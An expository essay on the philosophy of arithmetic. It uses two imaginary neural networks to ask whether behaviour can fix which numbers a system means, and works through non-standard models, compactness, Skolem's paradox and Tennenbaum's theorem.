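# Whether behaviour can show which numbers a system means

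## What is being asked when we ask which numbers a system means?

The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and arithmetic is the study of adding and multiplying them. We normally take people who use number words competently to be talking about these numbers. Philosophers of mathematics and of language have asked what makes that so, since "two" and "plus" are only sounds or marks that could have other meanings. They have also asked whether an observer could discover what a speaker means from what the speaker does. Both questions apply to children, professional mathematicians and machines.

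Tally is an imaginary neural network that learned arithmetic from examples of worked sums and written proofs. No programmer wrote a definition of addition into it. When given two numerals and a plus sign, it returns a numeral. When given a sentence of arithmetic, such as "adding in either order gives the same result", it accepts the sentence, rejects it or gives no verdict. It can write out proofs for many of the sentences it accepts. So far it has made no mistakes. The question is whether this record, or any extension of it, shows that Tally means the natural numbers by its number words and addition by "plus".

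### Sentences, models and the axioms of arithmetic

The vocabulary for the puzzle comes from model theory, the branch of logic that studies how languages can be interpreted. The formal language of arithmetic has four symbols of its own: 0, S (for "successor", the next number), + and ·. It also has variables, an equals sign and logical words such as "not", "if", "all" and "some". Its numerals are the expressions 0, S0, SS0 and so on. The language is first-order, which means that "all" and "some" range only over objects, not over properties or sets of those objects. A theory is a set of sentences, and it is a first-order theory if its language is first-order.

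Such a sentence is neither true nor false until it is interpreted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* explains that an interpretation adds the missing information: which objects "all" ranges over (the domain) and what each symbol stands for. An interpretation that makes every sentence of a theory true is a model of that theory. People who work on AI use "model" for a trained network, but here the word always has the logician's sense, and Tally is called a network or a system.

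The standard model of arithmetic has the natural numbers as its domain and gives S, + and · their ordinary meanings. It is the intended interpretation, meaning the one that people who use this vocabulary take themselves to be talking about. The axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) state its most important properties. The lecture notes *Math 557 Oct 29* set out these axioms as follows.

| Axiom | In words |
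| --- | --- |
| Sx ≠ 0 | Zero is not the successor of anything. |
| Sx = Sy → x = y | Different numbers have different successors. |
| x + 0 = x | Adding zero changes nothing. |
| x + Sy = S(x + y) | Adding the number after y gives the number after x + y. |
| x · 0 = 0 | Multiplying by zero gives zero. |
| x · Sy = x · y + x | Multiplying by the number after y adds one more x. |
| φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx)) → ∀x φ(x) | If φ holds of zero, and passes from each number to the next, then φ holds of every number. |

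The last line is the principle of induction, which stands for infinitely many axioms, one for each formula φ in the language. *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* (2013) gives a natural reason for letting φ be any formula: a formula built from zero, successor, addition, multiplication and logical words ought to express a determinate property of numbers. That reason is enough for ordinary mathematics, but here it assumes what is in doubt, that these symbols have a determinate meaning.

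The axioms for addition settle every particular sum. For 2 + 2, applying the fourth axiom twice and the third once gives SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0. Repeating these steps as needed proves any correct sum, and the first two axioms then refute any incorrect one. General statements usually need induction. For example, to prove that 0 + x = x for every x, we note that it holds at zero by the third axiom, and that if it holds for x, it also holds for Sx, because 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) by the fourth.

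PA does not prove everything that is true of the natural numbers. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, for any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic, there is some sentence it can neither prove nor refute (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). Logicians therefore distinguish PA from true arithmetic, the set of all first-order sentences true in the standard model. For every sentence of the language, true arithmetic contains either that sentence or its negation.

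### Why copies of the numbers do not count as rivals

Some alternative interpretations are easy to make and harmless. In one, the domain is the even numbers, 0 stands for zero, S means "add two", + means ordinary addition, and x · y means half the ordinary product of x and y. The numeral for 27 then stands for 54, yet every sentence of arithmetic keeps its truth value, because doubling matches the natural numbers one to one with the even numbers and preserves every operation. The double of x's ordinary successor is the new successor of the double of x, and the same holds for sums and products. Two structures that can be matched in this way are isomorphic, which means they have exactly the same form.

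Button and Walsh (2015) describe the general recipe in *Structure and Categoricity*. It works for any collection that can be matched one to one with the original domain. They connect it with two philosophical questions. Paul Benacerraf asked which object 27 is, since set theorists can build the numbers out of sets in more than one way and arithmetic works equally well with any of them. Hilary Putnam asked what the word "27" refers to, since a reshuffled interpretation makes all the same sentences true. Some philosophers conclude that "27" does not refer to any single object.

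Someone can accept that conclusion and still hold that arithmetic has a definite subject, because arithmetic is concerned with the pattern its objects form, not with which objects form it. It is common to count any structure isomorphic to the standard model as "the" standard model, and the question of which structure Tally's arithmetic is about is best read the same way. Answering it doesn't require distinguishing the numbers from the even numbers relabelled to play their role.

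The alternatives that do matter differ in form. A non-standard model of arithmetic is a structure in which the axioms are true but which is not isomorphic to the natural numbers. According to the Open Logic Project's *models of arithmetic*, every element of a standard model is the value of some numeral, but a non-standard model has at least one element that no numeral names. Such an element is larger than every ordinary number. PA has non-standard models, so it is not categorical, meaning that its models are not all isomorphic. In many theories this would not be a defect. Group theory, for example, is meant to have many different models so that it can apply in many areas of mathematics. But arithmetic, as Button and Walsh point out, is meant to describe one particular structure.

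### What an observer could have to go on

The most limited evidence about Tally is a finite list of the sums it has been given and the numerals it returned. Any actual test, however long, yields a list of this kind. Addition has a value for every pair of numbers, but the list covers only finitely many pairs.

A richer body of evidence would include everything Tally would answer or calculate, on any input, under suitable idealisation. The idealisation is unavoidable for people as well as machines. Leon Horsten observes in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen* (2012) that the universe presumably contains only finitely many written numerals, so nobody can compute every product. When we speak of computing all of them, we ignore limits of memory and material and imagine the same algorithm continuing. In this idealised sense, a function is computable if a fixed procedure finds its value for any input in finitely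 many steps. No observer ever has this idealised evidence. Horsten remarks that a child cannot conclusively demonstrate the ability to add arbitrary numbers, and neither can the whole community of mathematicians.

For a learned system, the gap between the record and the idealised answers also matters in practice. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested trained networks on addition and found that accuracy was nearly perfect up to the number of digits seen in training but collapsed beyond it. They also gave language models an explicit digit-by-digit rule for adding and asked them to write down every intermediate state before the sum. One model, Qwen3-32B, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. At 35 digits its accuracy was 39 percent. These were not the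 strongest systems of 2026, and better training or outside tools may well move the collapse to longer numbers, but any tested range will still be finite. The collapse also makes the idealisation hard to state, because it is unclear whether Tally, with more memory and time, would go on adding correctly or go on failing in whatever way it fails on very long numbers. Dismissing the failures as noise already assumes that addition is the function Tally computes, if imperfectly.

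The third body of evidence is every sentence Tally accepts. These sentences include general claims, such as that x + y = y + x for all x and y, which no list of sums entails. They can also conflict with the calculations. A network might accept all the axioms of PA and still return a wrong numeral for some long sum, and an observer would then have to decide which behaviour better reveals what the network means.

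We can generously suppose that Tally accepts exactly the sentences of true arithmetic. No machine could do this. If a procedure listed all and only the true sentences, we could decide any sentence by waiting for it or its negation to appear. The true sentences could then serve as the axioms of a consistent formal system that settles every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The supposition is still useful because a real system accepts only some of the true sentences, and these leave open whatever true arithmetic leaves open.

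### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

When the evidence fits several interpretations, we might conclude either that the interpretation is underdetermined or that it is indeterminate. Underdetermination means that the evidence does not single out one interpretation, whether or not one is correct, whereas indeterminacy means that nothing makes one interpretation correct and the others wrong. A detective with two suspects and too few clues faces underdetermination, and it would be absurd to infer that nobody in particular committed the crime.

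An old dispute between W. V. Quine and Noam Chomsky turned on this gap. As *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) recounts it, Quine recognised two ways of following a rule. A person may be guided by a rule that he or she can state, or a person's behaviour may merely fit a rule, in which case it also fits infinitely many others that give the same results. Quine complained that Chomsky needed something further, a rule that the speaker cannot state and yet really follows, in preference to all its equivalents. If there are facts of Chomsky's sort, behaviour underdetermines the rule but the rule is a definite one. If there are none, then for an unstated rule there is nothing left to discover. (Their dispute concerned rules that agree in every case. Two methods of adding on paper are rules of this kind, and a doubt about which of them Tally follows is not a doubt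 about whether it adds.)

Underdetermination by behaviour, then, implies indeterminacy of meaning only if nothing besides behaviour helps to fix meaning. Many people would reject that premise. A network's inner workings, its training history and its connections with human speakers might each help to fix what its words mean. A proof that Tally's sentences have several models does not settle whether they do.

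Horsten distinguishes three easily confused questions. The epistemological question is how we know that arithmetic is about a single structure. The metaphysical question is what the nature of that structure is. The reference-fixing question, the only one he takes up, is how we single out that structure so that our words are about it. He notes that Skolem and Putnam might be content with the indeterminacy view, which says that arithmetic has no interpretation unique up to isomorphism. Horsten presumes that it has one and asks how this came about. He compares this to asking how the word "molecule" came to refer to molecules, which one can do without first proving to a sceptic that molecules exist.

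Answering the reference-fixing question for Tally requires a theory of reference, an account of the facts that make Tally's numerals and plus sign stand for what they do. The answer to the observer's question, whether behaviour can reveal what Tally means, depends on which facts these are. If they are facts about how Tally calculates, tests of calculation are the right kind of evidence, even if they are incomplete, but if they are facts about where Tally's training data came from, the same tests might be almost irrelevant.

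### A wrong sum somewhere, or no wrong sentence anywhere

Two kinds of rival interpretation challenge the natural view of Tally. In the first, "plus" stands for a function that agrees with addition on every sum in the record but differs from it elsewhere. The best-known example is Saul Kripke's quus, which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If Tally has never been given a number as large as 57, its record fits quus as well as it fits addition. But the two functions differ for 68 and 57, since 68 plus 57 is 125 and 68 quus 57 is 5.

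In *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, Button and Smith discuss an imaginary sceptic, Thoralf, who worries that if PA has many models of different forms, accepting its theorems cannot be what makes the standard model the right one. They deny that this is Kripke's problem over again. Kripke's doubt is that a speaker might give a false sum consistently with all their past practice. Thoralf is considering speakers who accept PA, and PA proves every correct sum, so all its models agree about 68 + 57. Some non-standard models agree with the standard one on every sentence in the language of arithmetic, not only on sums.

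The two doubts differ in what further testing could achieve. One more question can rule out any particular rival to addition. If Tally answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, for example, that rules out quus. But other functions depart from addition only at larger numbers, and no finite number of questions can rule them all out, so a reply to this doubt has to explain what settles the untested cases. More questions in the language of arithmetic cannot rule out a non-standard model that agrees with the standard one on every sentence, because the answers will be the same whichever interpretation is correct. A reply to this second doubt has to appeal to something other than the list of accepted sentences, such as the way Tally carries out its calculations, a more expressive language, or some relation between Tally and the numbers that its sentences do not capture.

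Tally's acceptance of the axioms rules out quus if Tally uses "all" and "successor" with their ordinary meanings. The fourth axiom requires that, for all x and y, x + Sy be the successor of x + y. Quus breaks this axiom because 56 quus 56 is 112, while 56 quus 57 is 5 and not 113. A sceptic of Kripke's sort will reply that Tally has used those words only finitely often too, and that "all" might have meant something that covers only the cases so far. Thoralf doesn't need this reply, because he can leave the logical words and the whole record of sums as they are.

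Answering one doubt therefore does not answer the other. If we knew that Tally's plus sign yields the correct numeral for every pair of numerals, tested or untested, we could rule out quus and all similar functions, but we would still not know whether Tally's "every number" also includes elements that no numeral names. Conversely, Horsten's proposal against non-standard models relies on people having mastered an algorithm for adding any two numbers. He admits that a follower of Kripke may not grant this, and says he has nothing to add to the literature on that refusal.

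## How can every true sentence of arithmetic also be true of something else?

Suppose again that Tally accepts every true first-order sentence of arithmetic and rejects every false one. Structures other than the natural numbers also make every accepted sentence true and every rejected one false, and the usual proof of this takes only a few steps.

### A number greater than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest

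MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* gives the proof in its usual form. We add a new name, c, to the language of arithmetic, and we add infinitely many sentences about c to true arithmetic:

c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, c > 3, …

Here "x > y" is short for "x = y + Sz for some z". No natural number makes all these sentences true. If c stood for 1,000, for example, "c > 1,000" would be false. But any finite selection of the sentences can be true together. Suppose the selection is "c > 7", "c > 1,000" and a million sentences of true arithmetic. If we let c stand for 1,001 and leave the other symbols with their ordinary meanings, every sentence in the selection is true. This always works, because a finite selection contains only finitely many numerals and we can let c stand for a number larger than all of them.

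By the compactness theorem, if every finite selection from a set of first-order sentences has a model, then the whole set has one. This follows from Gödel's completeness theorem, from which Reid (2018) starts in *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem*. By that theorem, any set of first-order sentences without a model proves a contradiction. A proof has finitely many lines, so it uses only finitely many sentences from the set, and those sentences would have no model either. We have just seen that every finite selection from our enlarged set has a model, so the whole enlarged set has one too.

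In that model, c names an element greater than the value of every numeral. If we drop the name from the language, the element remains and all of true arithmetic is still true. The model can't be isomorphic to the natural numbers, because a matching that preserved zero and successor would have to pair 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and so on, which would use up all the natural numbers and leave none to pair with that element.

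A first-order sentence of arithmetic cannot forbid such an element with the claim "no number is greater than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest", because it has finite length and so cannot mention every numeral.

The compactness argument shows that a model exists but not what its elements are. The Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem, after whom the sceptic Thoralf is presumably named, published a more concrete proof in 1933 and 1934, in which he built the new elements out of functions. Di Giorgio (2010), in *Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic*, traces the compactness proof to a 1950 paper by Leon Henkin, although textbooks often credit it to Skolem.

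Skolem used as his elements the functions from numbers to numbers that can be defined in the language of arithmetic. The function whose value is always 7 serves as 7, and f(x) = x serves as c, since it eventually exceeds any constant. Functions are added and multiplied value by value. Ordering them is harder, because one function may be larger than another at even numbers and smaller at odd numbers. Skolem therefore listed the functions and compared them at an infinite series of sample numbers. To choose the samples, he started with the first two functions and kept an infinite set of numbers on which one was always smaller than the other, always equal to it or always larger. He thinned this set in the same way for the third function, and so on, taking a sample number from each stage. Any two functions then compare the same way at all but finitely many samples, which settles their order. If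 they are equal at all but finitely many samples, they count as the same element. Skolem showed that every true sentence of arithmetic is also true of these elements.

### How the extra elements are arranged

True arithmetic includes the sentence "every number less than 3 is 0, 1 or 2", and a similar sentence for every other numeral, so no non-standard element is less than an ordinary number. It also includes the sentence that, of any two different numbers, one is less than the other. All the non-standard elements therefore come after all the ordinary numbers.

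Every number except 0 is the successor of some number, so c is the successor of an element c − 1. This element is also non-standard, because the successor of an ordinary number is ordinary. The same reasoning gives c − 2, c − 3 and so on. Every number also has a successor, which gives c + 1, c + 2 and so on. So c belongs to a block with no first or last member, ordered like the integers (the whole numbers, negative as well as positive).

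The number 2c is in a later block than c. Since c is greater than every ordinary number n, c + c is greater than every c + n, so we can never reach 2c by counting up from c. For the same reason, 3c is in a later block than 2c. The product c · c comes after every ordinary multiple of c.

Halving c takes us to an earlier block. "Every number is even or odd" is a true sentence of arithmetic, so it holds here too, and either c or c − 1 is twice some element h. (In Skolem's construction, c is even if all but finitely many of the sample numbers are even.) This h is non-standard, because if it were ordinary, 2h and 2h + 1 would be ordinary too, and one of them is c. The distance from h up to c is at least h, which is more than any ordinary number, so h lies in an earlier block than c. Halving h gives a still earlier block, and we can repeat this forever.

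Between any two blocks there is another. If a and b lie in different blocks, a + b is either even or odd, so there is an element halfway between them, give or take one half. Its distance from each is larger than any ordinary number, so it lies in a third block. There is also no first or last block.

A collection is countable if we can pair its members one to one with some or all of the natural numbers. All countable collections ordered in the way just described have the same order as the fractions. Therefore, all countable non-standard models of true arithmetic have the same order as one another. MIT OpenCourseWare describes this order as the ordinary numbers followed by copies of the integers, with the copies arranged like the fractions.

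But models with the same order can still differ in their addition and multiplication. Reid shows that PA has as many countable non-standard models of different forms as there are real numbers. The proof starts from a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. Adding the sentence to PA gives one consistent theory, and adding its negation gives another. Each of these theories leaves some further sentence open, so we can keep dividing them in the same way without end. Two different series of choices disagree about some sentence, so no model of one has the same form as a model of the other. The order of these models is easy to picture, but by Tennenbaum's theorem, which the next section discusses, no procedure can compute their addition or multiplication.

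### Why no formula picks out the ordinary numbers

The principle of induction seems to exclude c. It appears to mean that we can reach every number from 0 by repeatedly adding one, and we cannot reach c that way. Induction also implies that if any number has a property, some least number has it. But there is no least non-standard element, because if c is non-standard, so is c − 1.

These principles still hold in the model because, in first-order arithmetic, they cover only properties that some formula expresses. Suppose a formula φ were true of exactly the ordinary numbers in a non-standard model. Then φ would be true of 0, and whenever it was true of an element it would be true of the next, because the successor of an ordinary number is ordinary. The induction axiom for φ is true in the model, so φ would have to be true of every element, including c, which is not an ordinary number. So no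 formula is true of exactly the ordinary numbers. No formula is true of exactly the non-standard elements either, since its negation would be true of exactly the ordinary ones.

It follows that any formula true of every ordinary number in a non-standard model is also true of some non-standard element. Logicians call this overspill. For example, "2x is less than c" is true of every ordinary x, and it is also true of an element about a third the size of c. (The argument allows a formula to mention particular elements such as c.)

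Gaifman observes in *Non-Standard Models in a Broader Perspective* that a model is non-standard because part of it begins at 0 and is closed under successor, yet leaves out some of the model's elements. Someone describing the model from outside can pick out this part, but no formula of arithmetic interpreted inside the model defines it. So asking Tally whether all its numbers are finite does not help if it has to answer in the language of arithmetic. If its numbers include non-standard elements, any formula it gives to define "finite" that is true of all the ordinary numbers will also be true of some non-standard elements.

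People also use their words for numbers in theories of sets and real numbers, but adding this vocabulary doesn't solve the problem. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the compactness argument works equally well for a larger first-order language. We take all the true sentences of that language, add c with the same list of inequalities, and again get a model with non-standard elements among its "natural numbers".

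### Two systems that agree about every sum

Tally accepts true arithmetic. A second imaginary network, Ledger, accepts PA, the sentence "PA is inconsistent" and everything that follows from them. Ledger is more realistic than Tally in one respect, because a program can list everything Ledger accepts, which is impossible for true arithmetic.

Ledger's extra sentence can be written in arithmetic because Gödel introduced a way to assign a number, called a code, to every string of symbols, and hence to every proof. A formula of arithmetic can then express "x is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from PA". For any particular number, we can settle whether this formula is true in finitely many steps, by decoding the number and checking the lines of the supposed proof. "PA is inconsistent" is the sentence that some number x is the code of such a proof.

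The sentence stating that PA is inconsistent is false of the ordinary numbers, because they are a model of PA and a theory with a model doesn't prove contradictions. But Ledger does not contradict itself by accepting the sentence. Since PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so adding the sentence to PA produces no contradiction. Ledger's theory therefore has a model by the completeness theorem, and that model must be non-standard.

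If we ask Ledger whether 0 is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, it answers no, because PA proves that it is not. It gives the same answer for 1, 2 and every other numeral, yet it maintains that some number is the code of such a proof. In any model of Ledger's theory, this number is non-standard. The "proof" it codes has more lines than any ordinary number, so nobody could write it out or follow it to the end. Gaifman mentions the corresponding case in set theory, where logicians study models that contain a non-standard proof of a contradiction from the usual axioms. He sees nothing odd in their studying the consequences of a sentence they believe to be false.

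No finite check can refute Ledger's claim, because checking one number, or a billion, gives the answers Ledger already gives. But a finite check could in principle support Ledger against Tally. If someone found a proof of 0 = 1 from PA, its code would be an example of what Ledger says exists, and Tally's sentence "PA is consistent" would be false.

No calculation could expose a mistake in anything that Ledger accepts. Suppose Ledger accepted a false claim that every number passes a certain test, where applying the test to any one number is a finite calculation. Some ordinary number would fail the test, and PA would prove that it fails. Ledger would then accept a contradiction, but we know that its theory is consistent. Its false claims must therefore be of other kinds, such as claims that something exists. For example, a program could go through the proofs from PA one by one and halt if it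 finds a proof of 0 = 1. Ledger predicts that this program will halt, and however long we run it, Ledger can answer that it hasn't halted yet.

We could take Ledger's number words to mean the elements of a non-standard model, since this makes everything it accepts true. Or we could take them to mean the ordinary numbers and say that Ledger is wrong about them, as people sometimes are. Ledger's sentences don't settle which reading is right. Even if we choose the first, they don't settle which non-standard model Ledger means, since its theory has many.

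All of Tally's sentences, by contrast, are true of the ordinary numbers, so we can interpret it as meaning those numbers without attributing any error to it. The sentences a system accepts can therefore give us some reason to think it does not mean the ordinary numbers, as with Ledger. But even a complete and correct list of sentences does not rule out the non-standard models.

This matters more for number words than for most others. MIT OpenCourseWare compares them with the name "Fido", which refers to a particular dog partly because of our dealings with that dog. We have no such dealings with numbers, and we use only the beginning of the number series when we count everyday objects. Mathematical words may therefore seem to get nearly all their meaning from the theories in which we use them. If so, it is troubling that even the full set of true arithmetic sentences is true of structures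 with different forms.

### What a proof still guarantees

This doesn't cast doubt on theorems, because a sentence that follows from the axioms of PA is true in every model of PA. When Tally proves that x + y = y + x for all x and y, the result holds for the ordinary numbers and also for c and 2c in any model that has them. So someone can use the theorem without knowing which model Tally means.

The same goes for a machine-checked proof, in which a program has verified each step. If the checker works properly and the proof uses only the axioms of PA, we can trust that the result is true of the ordinary numbers, whether Tally or Ledger produced it. For example, if either of them proves from PA alone that a program halts on every input, then the program halts on every ordinary input after an ordinary number of steps.

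However, we do need to look at the axioms. Ledger can also give a valid proof that the program searching for contradictions in PA will halt. That proof uses Ledger's additional axiom, and its conclusion is false of the ordinary numbers. A checker that accepts the axiom will find no faulty step.

### Sets that are uncountable only from the inside

Skolem first noticed unintended models in set theory, through a result about the sizes of models. Leopold Löwenheim proved in 1915 that any first-order sentence with a model has a countable model, and Skolem extended this to sets of sentences in the early 1920s. The modern version, the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, is that any infinite model of a countable set of first-order sentences has a countable part in which exactly the same sentences are true.

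To find such a part, we begin with countably many elements of the larger model. Whenever some element stands in a relation the language can express to elements we have already chosen, we add one such element. The language has only countably many formulas, so each round adds only countably many elements. We repeat this for rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, and combine the results. The resulting collection is still countable, and it contains an example for every true claim of existence about its own members. This ensures that every sentence has the same truth value in the collection as in the larger model.

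The upward version of the theorem gives models as large as we like. To prove it, we add as many new names as we want elements, add sentences stating that these names all refer to different things, and apply compactness. True arithmetic therefore has uncountable models, which are non-standard because no uncountable collection can be matched one-to-one with the natural numbers. The downward version alone does not show that non-standard models exist, since the natural numbers are already countable.

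In set theory, the downward version leads to Skolem's paradox. Georg Cantor proved that some sets are uncountable, among them the set of all real numbers and the set of all sets of natural numbers. His proof can be carried out from the standard first-order axioms of set theory. If those axioms have a model, then by the downward version they have a countable one, M. The sentence "there is an uncountable set" is true in M, so some element m satisfies the definition of "uncountable" in M. Yet M has only countably many elements, so only countably many of them can be members of m.

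The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* explains why the paradox is not a contradiction. An infinite set is uncountable if no function matches its members one to one with the natural numbers. In M, "function" covers only the functions that are elements of M. A function matching m with the natural numbers exists, but it isn't an element of M. So m is countable from outside M, but the sentence "m is uncountable" is true when we restrict its quantifiers to M.

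The axioms do not prevent this, because their meaning also changes in M. One axiom guarantees that every set has a set of all its subsets. In M, this requires only a set of all the subsets that belong to M, and most subsets of an infinite set do not belong to M. So M can contain something that plays the role of "the set of all sets of natural numbers" and still be countable.

Not every notion varies in this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if a model's element satisfies the formula for "x has seventeen members", then exactly seventeen things stand in the model's membership relation to it. But Skolem suspected that some notions much simpler than "uncountable" might vary. Janè (2001), in *Reflections on Skolem’s Relativity of Set-Theoretical Concepts*, finds two such suggestions in a 1922 paper: that a set with infinitely many members might count as finite in a model,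 and that two models of set theory might contain different versions of the number series. Skolem had no proof of either at the time, but both happen in models with non-standard numbers. In such a model, the set of all numbers below c counts as finite, although it contains every ordinary number.

### What Skolem concluded

In the 1922 paper, Skolem argued that set-theoretic notions are relative once we rely on axioms to explain them, and that set theory is unsuitable as a foundation for mathematics. Historians disagree about how strong he meant the first claim to be. According to the traditional reading, Skolem thought the old contradictions had discredited the informal idea of a set and left only the axioms. He concluded, on this reading, that being uncountable is nothing more than being uncountable in some model. Paul Benacerraf reads the paper more narrowly, as an attack on the claim that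 axiomatic set theory can serve as a foundation. Janè reads it as a challenge to anyone who believes in uncountable sets to justify that belief by something other than laying down axioms. On none of these readings did Skolem prove that uncountable sets do not exist, and the theorem doesn't show this either.

Skolem at first took a different view of arithmetic. In 1922 he regarded it as "clear, natural and not open to question", and part of his complaint was that people wanted to base it on something more doubtful. By 1929 he was less confident. Di Giorgio quotes him that year as thinking it very probable that no axioms could completely characterise mathematical concepts, including that of a natural number, and wondering whether the categoricity of mathematics might be an illusion. He proved the result for finite systems of axioms in 1933 and a year later extended it to countably infinite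 sets of sentences, including the set of all true sentences of arithmetic.

Gaifman argues that Skolem drew opposite lessons from set theory and arithmetic. Skolem doubted that any sets are uncountable in an absolute sense, and countable models of set theory supported this doubt by showing how to do without such sets. He did not doubt the natural numbers, so he took non-standard models of arithmetic as showing a failing in formal axioms. Skolem stated his 1934 theorem as the claim that there is a system N* that is not isomorphic to the system N of natural numbers, although every sentence of the language that is true of N is also true of N*. This wording supports Gaifman's reading, because Skolem refers to the natural numbers without hesitation and compares another structure with them. On this reading, he was claiming that the true sentences don't single out one structure, not that it is indeterminate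 which structure we mean.

Skolem's 1929 remark fits this reading less well, since someone who suspects that categoricity is an illusion may be doubting more than the power of axioms. Skolem later moved further in that direction, and Janè reports that by 1958 he considered all mathematical notions relative. Hilary Putnam later used the same theorems to raise doubts about reference in general.

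## Does the ability to calculate or count rule out the other models?

Accepting more sentences of arithmetic cannot exclude the non-standard models, but Tally can also calculate. When we give it the numerals for 68 and 57, it goes through some procedure and returns the numeral for 125. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no procedure can add the elements of a non-standard model of PA. Several philosophers have concluded that a speaker who accepts PA and adds by a procedure must mean the ordinary numbers, or at least a structure of the same form.

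### What no procedure can do

Procedures work on written symbols, so we have to label a model's elements before we can ask whether a procedure adds them. If the model is countable, we can use the ordinary numbers as labels, one for each element, in any order. Addition in the model then becomes a function on labels. For example, if c has the label 12, the model's 1 has the label 3, and c + 1 has the label 5, this function maps 12 and 3 to 5. The model's addition is computable if some choice of labels makes this function computable. In the standard model, we can label every number with itself.

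According to Tennenbaum's theorem, neither addition nor multiplication is computable in a countable non-standard model of PA, however we label its elements. An uncountable model has too many elements to label, so the question of computing its addition doesn't arise, as Button and Smith point out. The standard model is therefore the only model of PA with computable addition, if we count isomorphic models as one.

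Finding successors is much easier than adding. Since the blocks of a countable non-standard model have the same order as the fractions, we can name each non-standard element with a fraction for its block and an integer for its place in the block. The successor of (2/3, −4) is (2/3, −3). To see which of two elements is larger, we compare their fractions and, if these are equal, their integers. But we can't work out the sum of (2/3, −4) and (5/7, 0) from this notation alone, and by Tennenbaum's theorem no procedure could find all such sums.

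### How one element stores an uncomputable set

Kaye's *Tennenbaum's Theorem* divides the proof into two parts. One part shows that some element of the model stores a set of ordinary numbers that no procedure can compute. The other shows that we could read this set if we could add in the model. The version below avoids overspill, which Kaye's proof uses. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (Hermes and Kirst, 2024) credits the idea to a 2014 post by Henning Makholm.

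We number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and run each program with its own number as the input. Let A be the set of programs that halt with output 0, and let B be the set that halt with output 1. Many programs are in neither set, because they give some other output or run forever.

No program can separate A from B. Suppose a program answered 1 for every member of A, 0 for every member of B, and either 0 or 1 for everything else. This program has a number, d. If it answers 1 when given d, then d belongs to B and the answer should have been 0. If it answers 0, then d belongs to A and the answer should have been 1. Any set that contains all of A and none of B is therefore uncomputable.

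Now let M be a non-standard model of PA, and let C be the set of ordinary numbers n for which the sentence "program n halts with output 0 on input n" is true in M. Every member of A belongs to C, because if a program really halts, PA proves that it does. No member of B belongs to C, because PA also proves that the program halts with output 1 and that no program halts with two different outputs. C is therefore uncomputable. (C may contain programs that are not in A. In M, a program can "halt" after a non-standard number of steps, although it really runs forever.)

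An ordinary number can store a finite set in its prime factors. If we count the primes from zero, 3 is prime number 1 and 7 is prime number 3, so 3 · 7 = 21 stores the set containing 1 and 3. For any property expressible in its language and any bound k, PA proves that some number is divisible by prime number n for exactly those n below k that have the property. The proof is by induction on k, and at each step we multiply by the next prime if the next n has the property. This holds for every k in M, including non-standard k. Every ordinary number is below any non-standard k, so M has an element b that stores the whole infinite set C.

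Suppose that some procedure could add the elements of M. To find out whether 3 belongs to C, we would need to know whether 7 divides b. PA proves that every number has exactly one quotient and remainder when we divide it by 7, so there is exactly one element y and one remainder r from 0 to 6 such that

y + y + y + y + y + y + y + r = b.

We could go through the labels in turn, trying each element as y with each of the seven remainders, until the sum came to b. The search would end, because the right y has some label. Then 3 would belong to C if and only if r was 0. The same method would work for every other ordinary number, so we could compute C. But C is uncomputable, so no procedure adds the elements of M.

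Kaye notes that theories much weaker than PA are enough for this result. For instance, it still holds if we allow induction only for formulas in which "all" and "some" range over numbers below a stated limit. But it fails if we drop induction altogether. The Open Logic Project describes a model of the remaining axioms that consists of the ordinary numbers and one extra element, a, which is its own successor. Any sum or product that includes a is a, except that 0 times a is 0. A schoolchild could calculate in this model, but it isn't a model of PA, because induction proves that no number is its own successor.

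### From an adding procedure to the standard model

In *Computational Structuralism* (2005), Halbach and Horsten used Tennenbaum's theorem to explain how we manage to talk about the standard model, and Horsten restated the argument in 2012. We accept the axioms of PA, so our number words must have an interpretation in which these axioms are true. We also add by following an algorithm we learned as children, so "plus" must stand for a function that an algorithm can calculate. By Church's thesis, any function that people can calculate by an algorithm is computable in the mathematician's sense. Tennenbaum's theorem then implies that the interpretation has the same form as the natural numbers.

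The axioms and the adding procedure each exclude models that the other allows. The axioms exclude the model with the extra element a, in which addition is easy to calculate, and the adding procedure excludes the non-standard models, in which all the axioms are true. An ability to find successors could not replace the ability to add, because non-standard models can have a computable successor, as the pairs of fractions and integers show.

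Horsten takes the idea of calculating with numbers literally. We calculate with numerals, using the way they are built from digits, so he proposes that the elements of an intended model are themselves numerals in some usable notation. He contrasts this with a model made of arbitrary physical objects, in which a star is zero, some mud is one, and a shoe and a cat's hair are other numbers. This model can have exactly the same form as the natural numbers, but nobody could calculate with it. In *The Intended Model of Arithmetic*, Quinon and Zdanowski argue similarly from human psychology. They hold that we learn what numbers are by learning to count with them, and that people can compute only what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, can.

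On Horsten's account, speakers don't have to know that they are using an algorithm, let alone know Tennenbaum's theorem. They only have to use one. Tally could therefore meet the condition without being able to describe how it adds. (Whether a finite record of sums can show that it uses an adding algorithm is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

The argument also applies to Ledger, the network that accepts PA together with the false sentence "PA is inconsistent". All the models of Ledger's theory are non-standard, and none is computable. Lutz uses the theory as an example of this in *A theory which really doesn't have a computable model*. If Ledger has a procedure for adding everything it calls a number, no interpretation can fit that procedure and also make all of Ledger's sentences true. This is a reason to interpret Ledger as mistaken about the ordinary numbers rather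 than correct about others.

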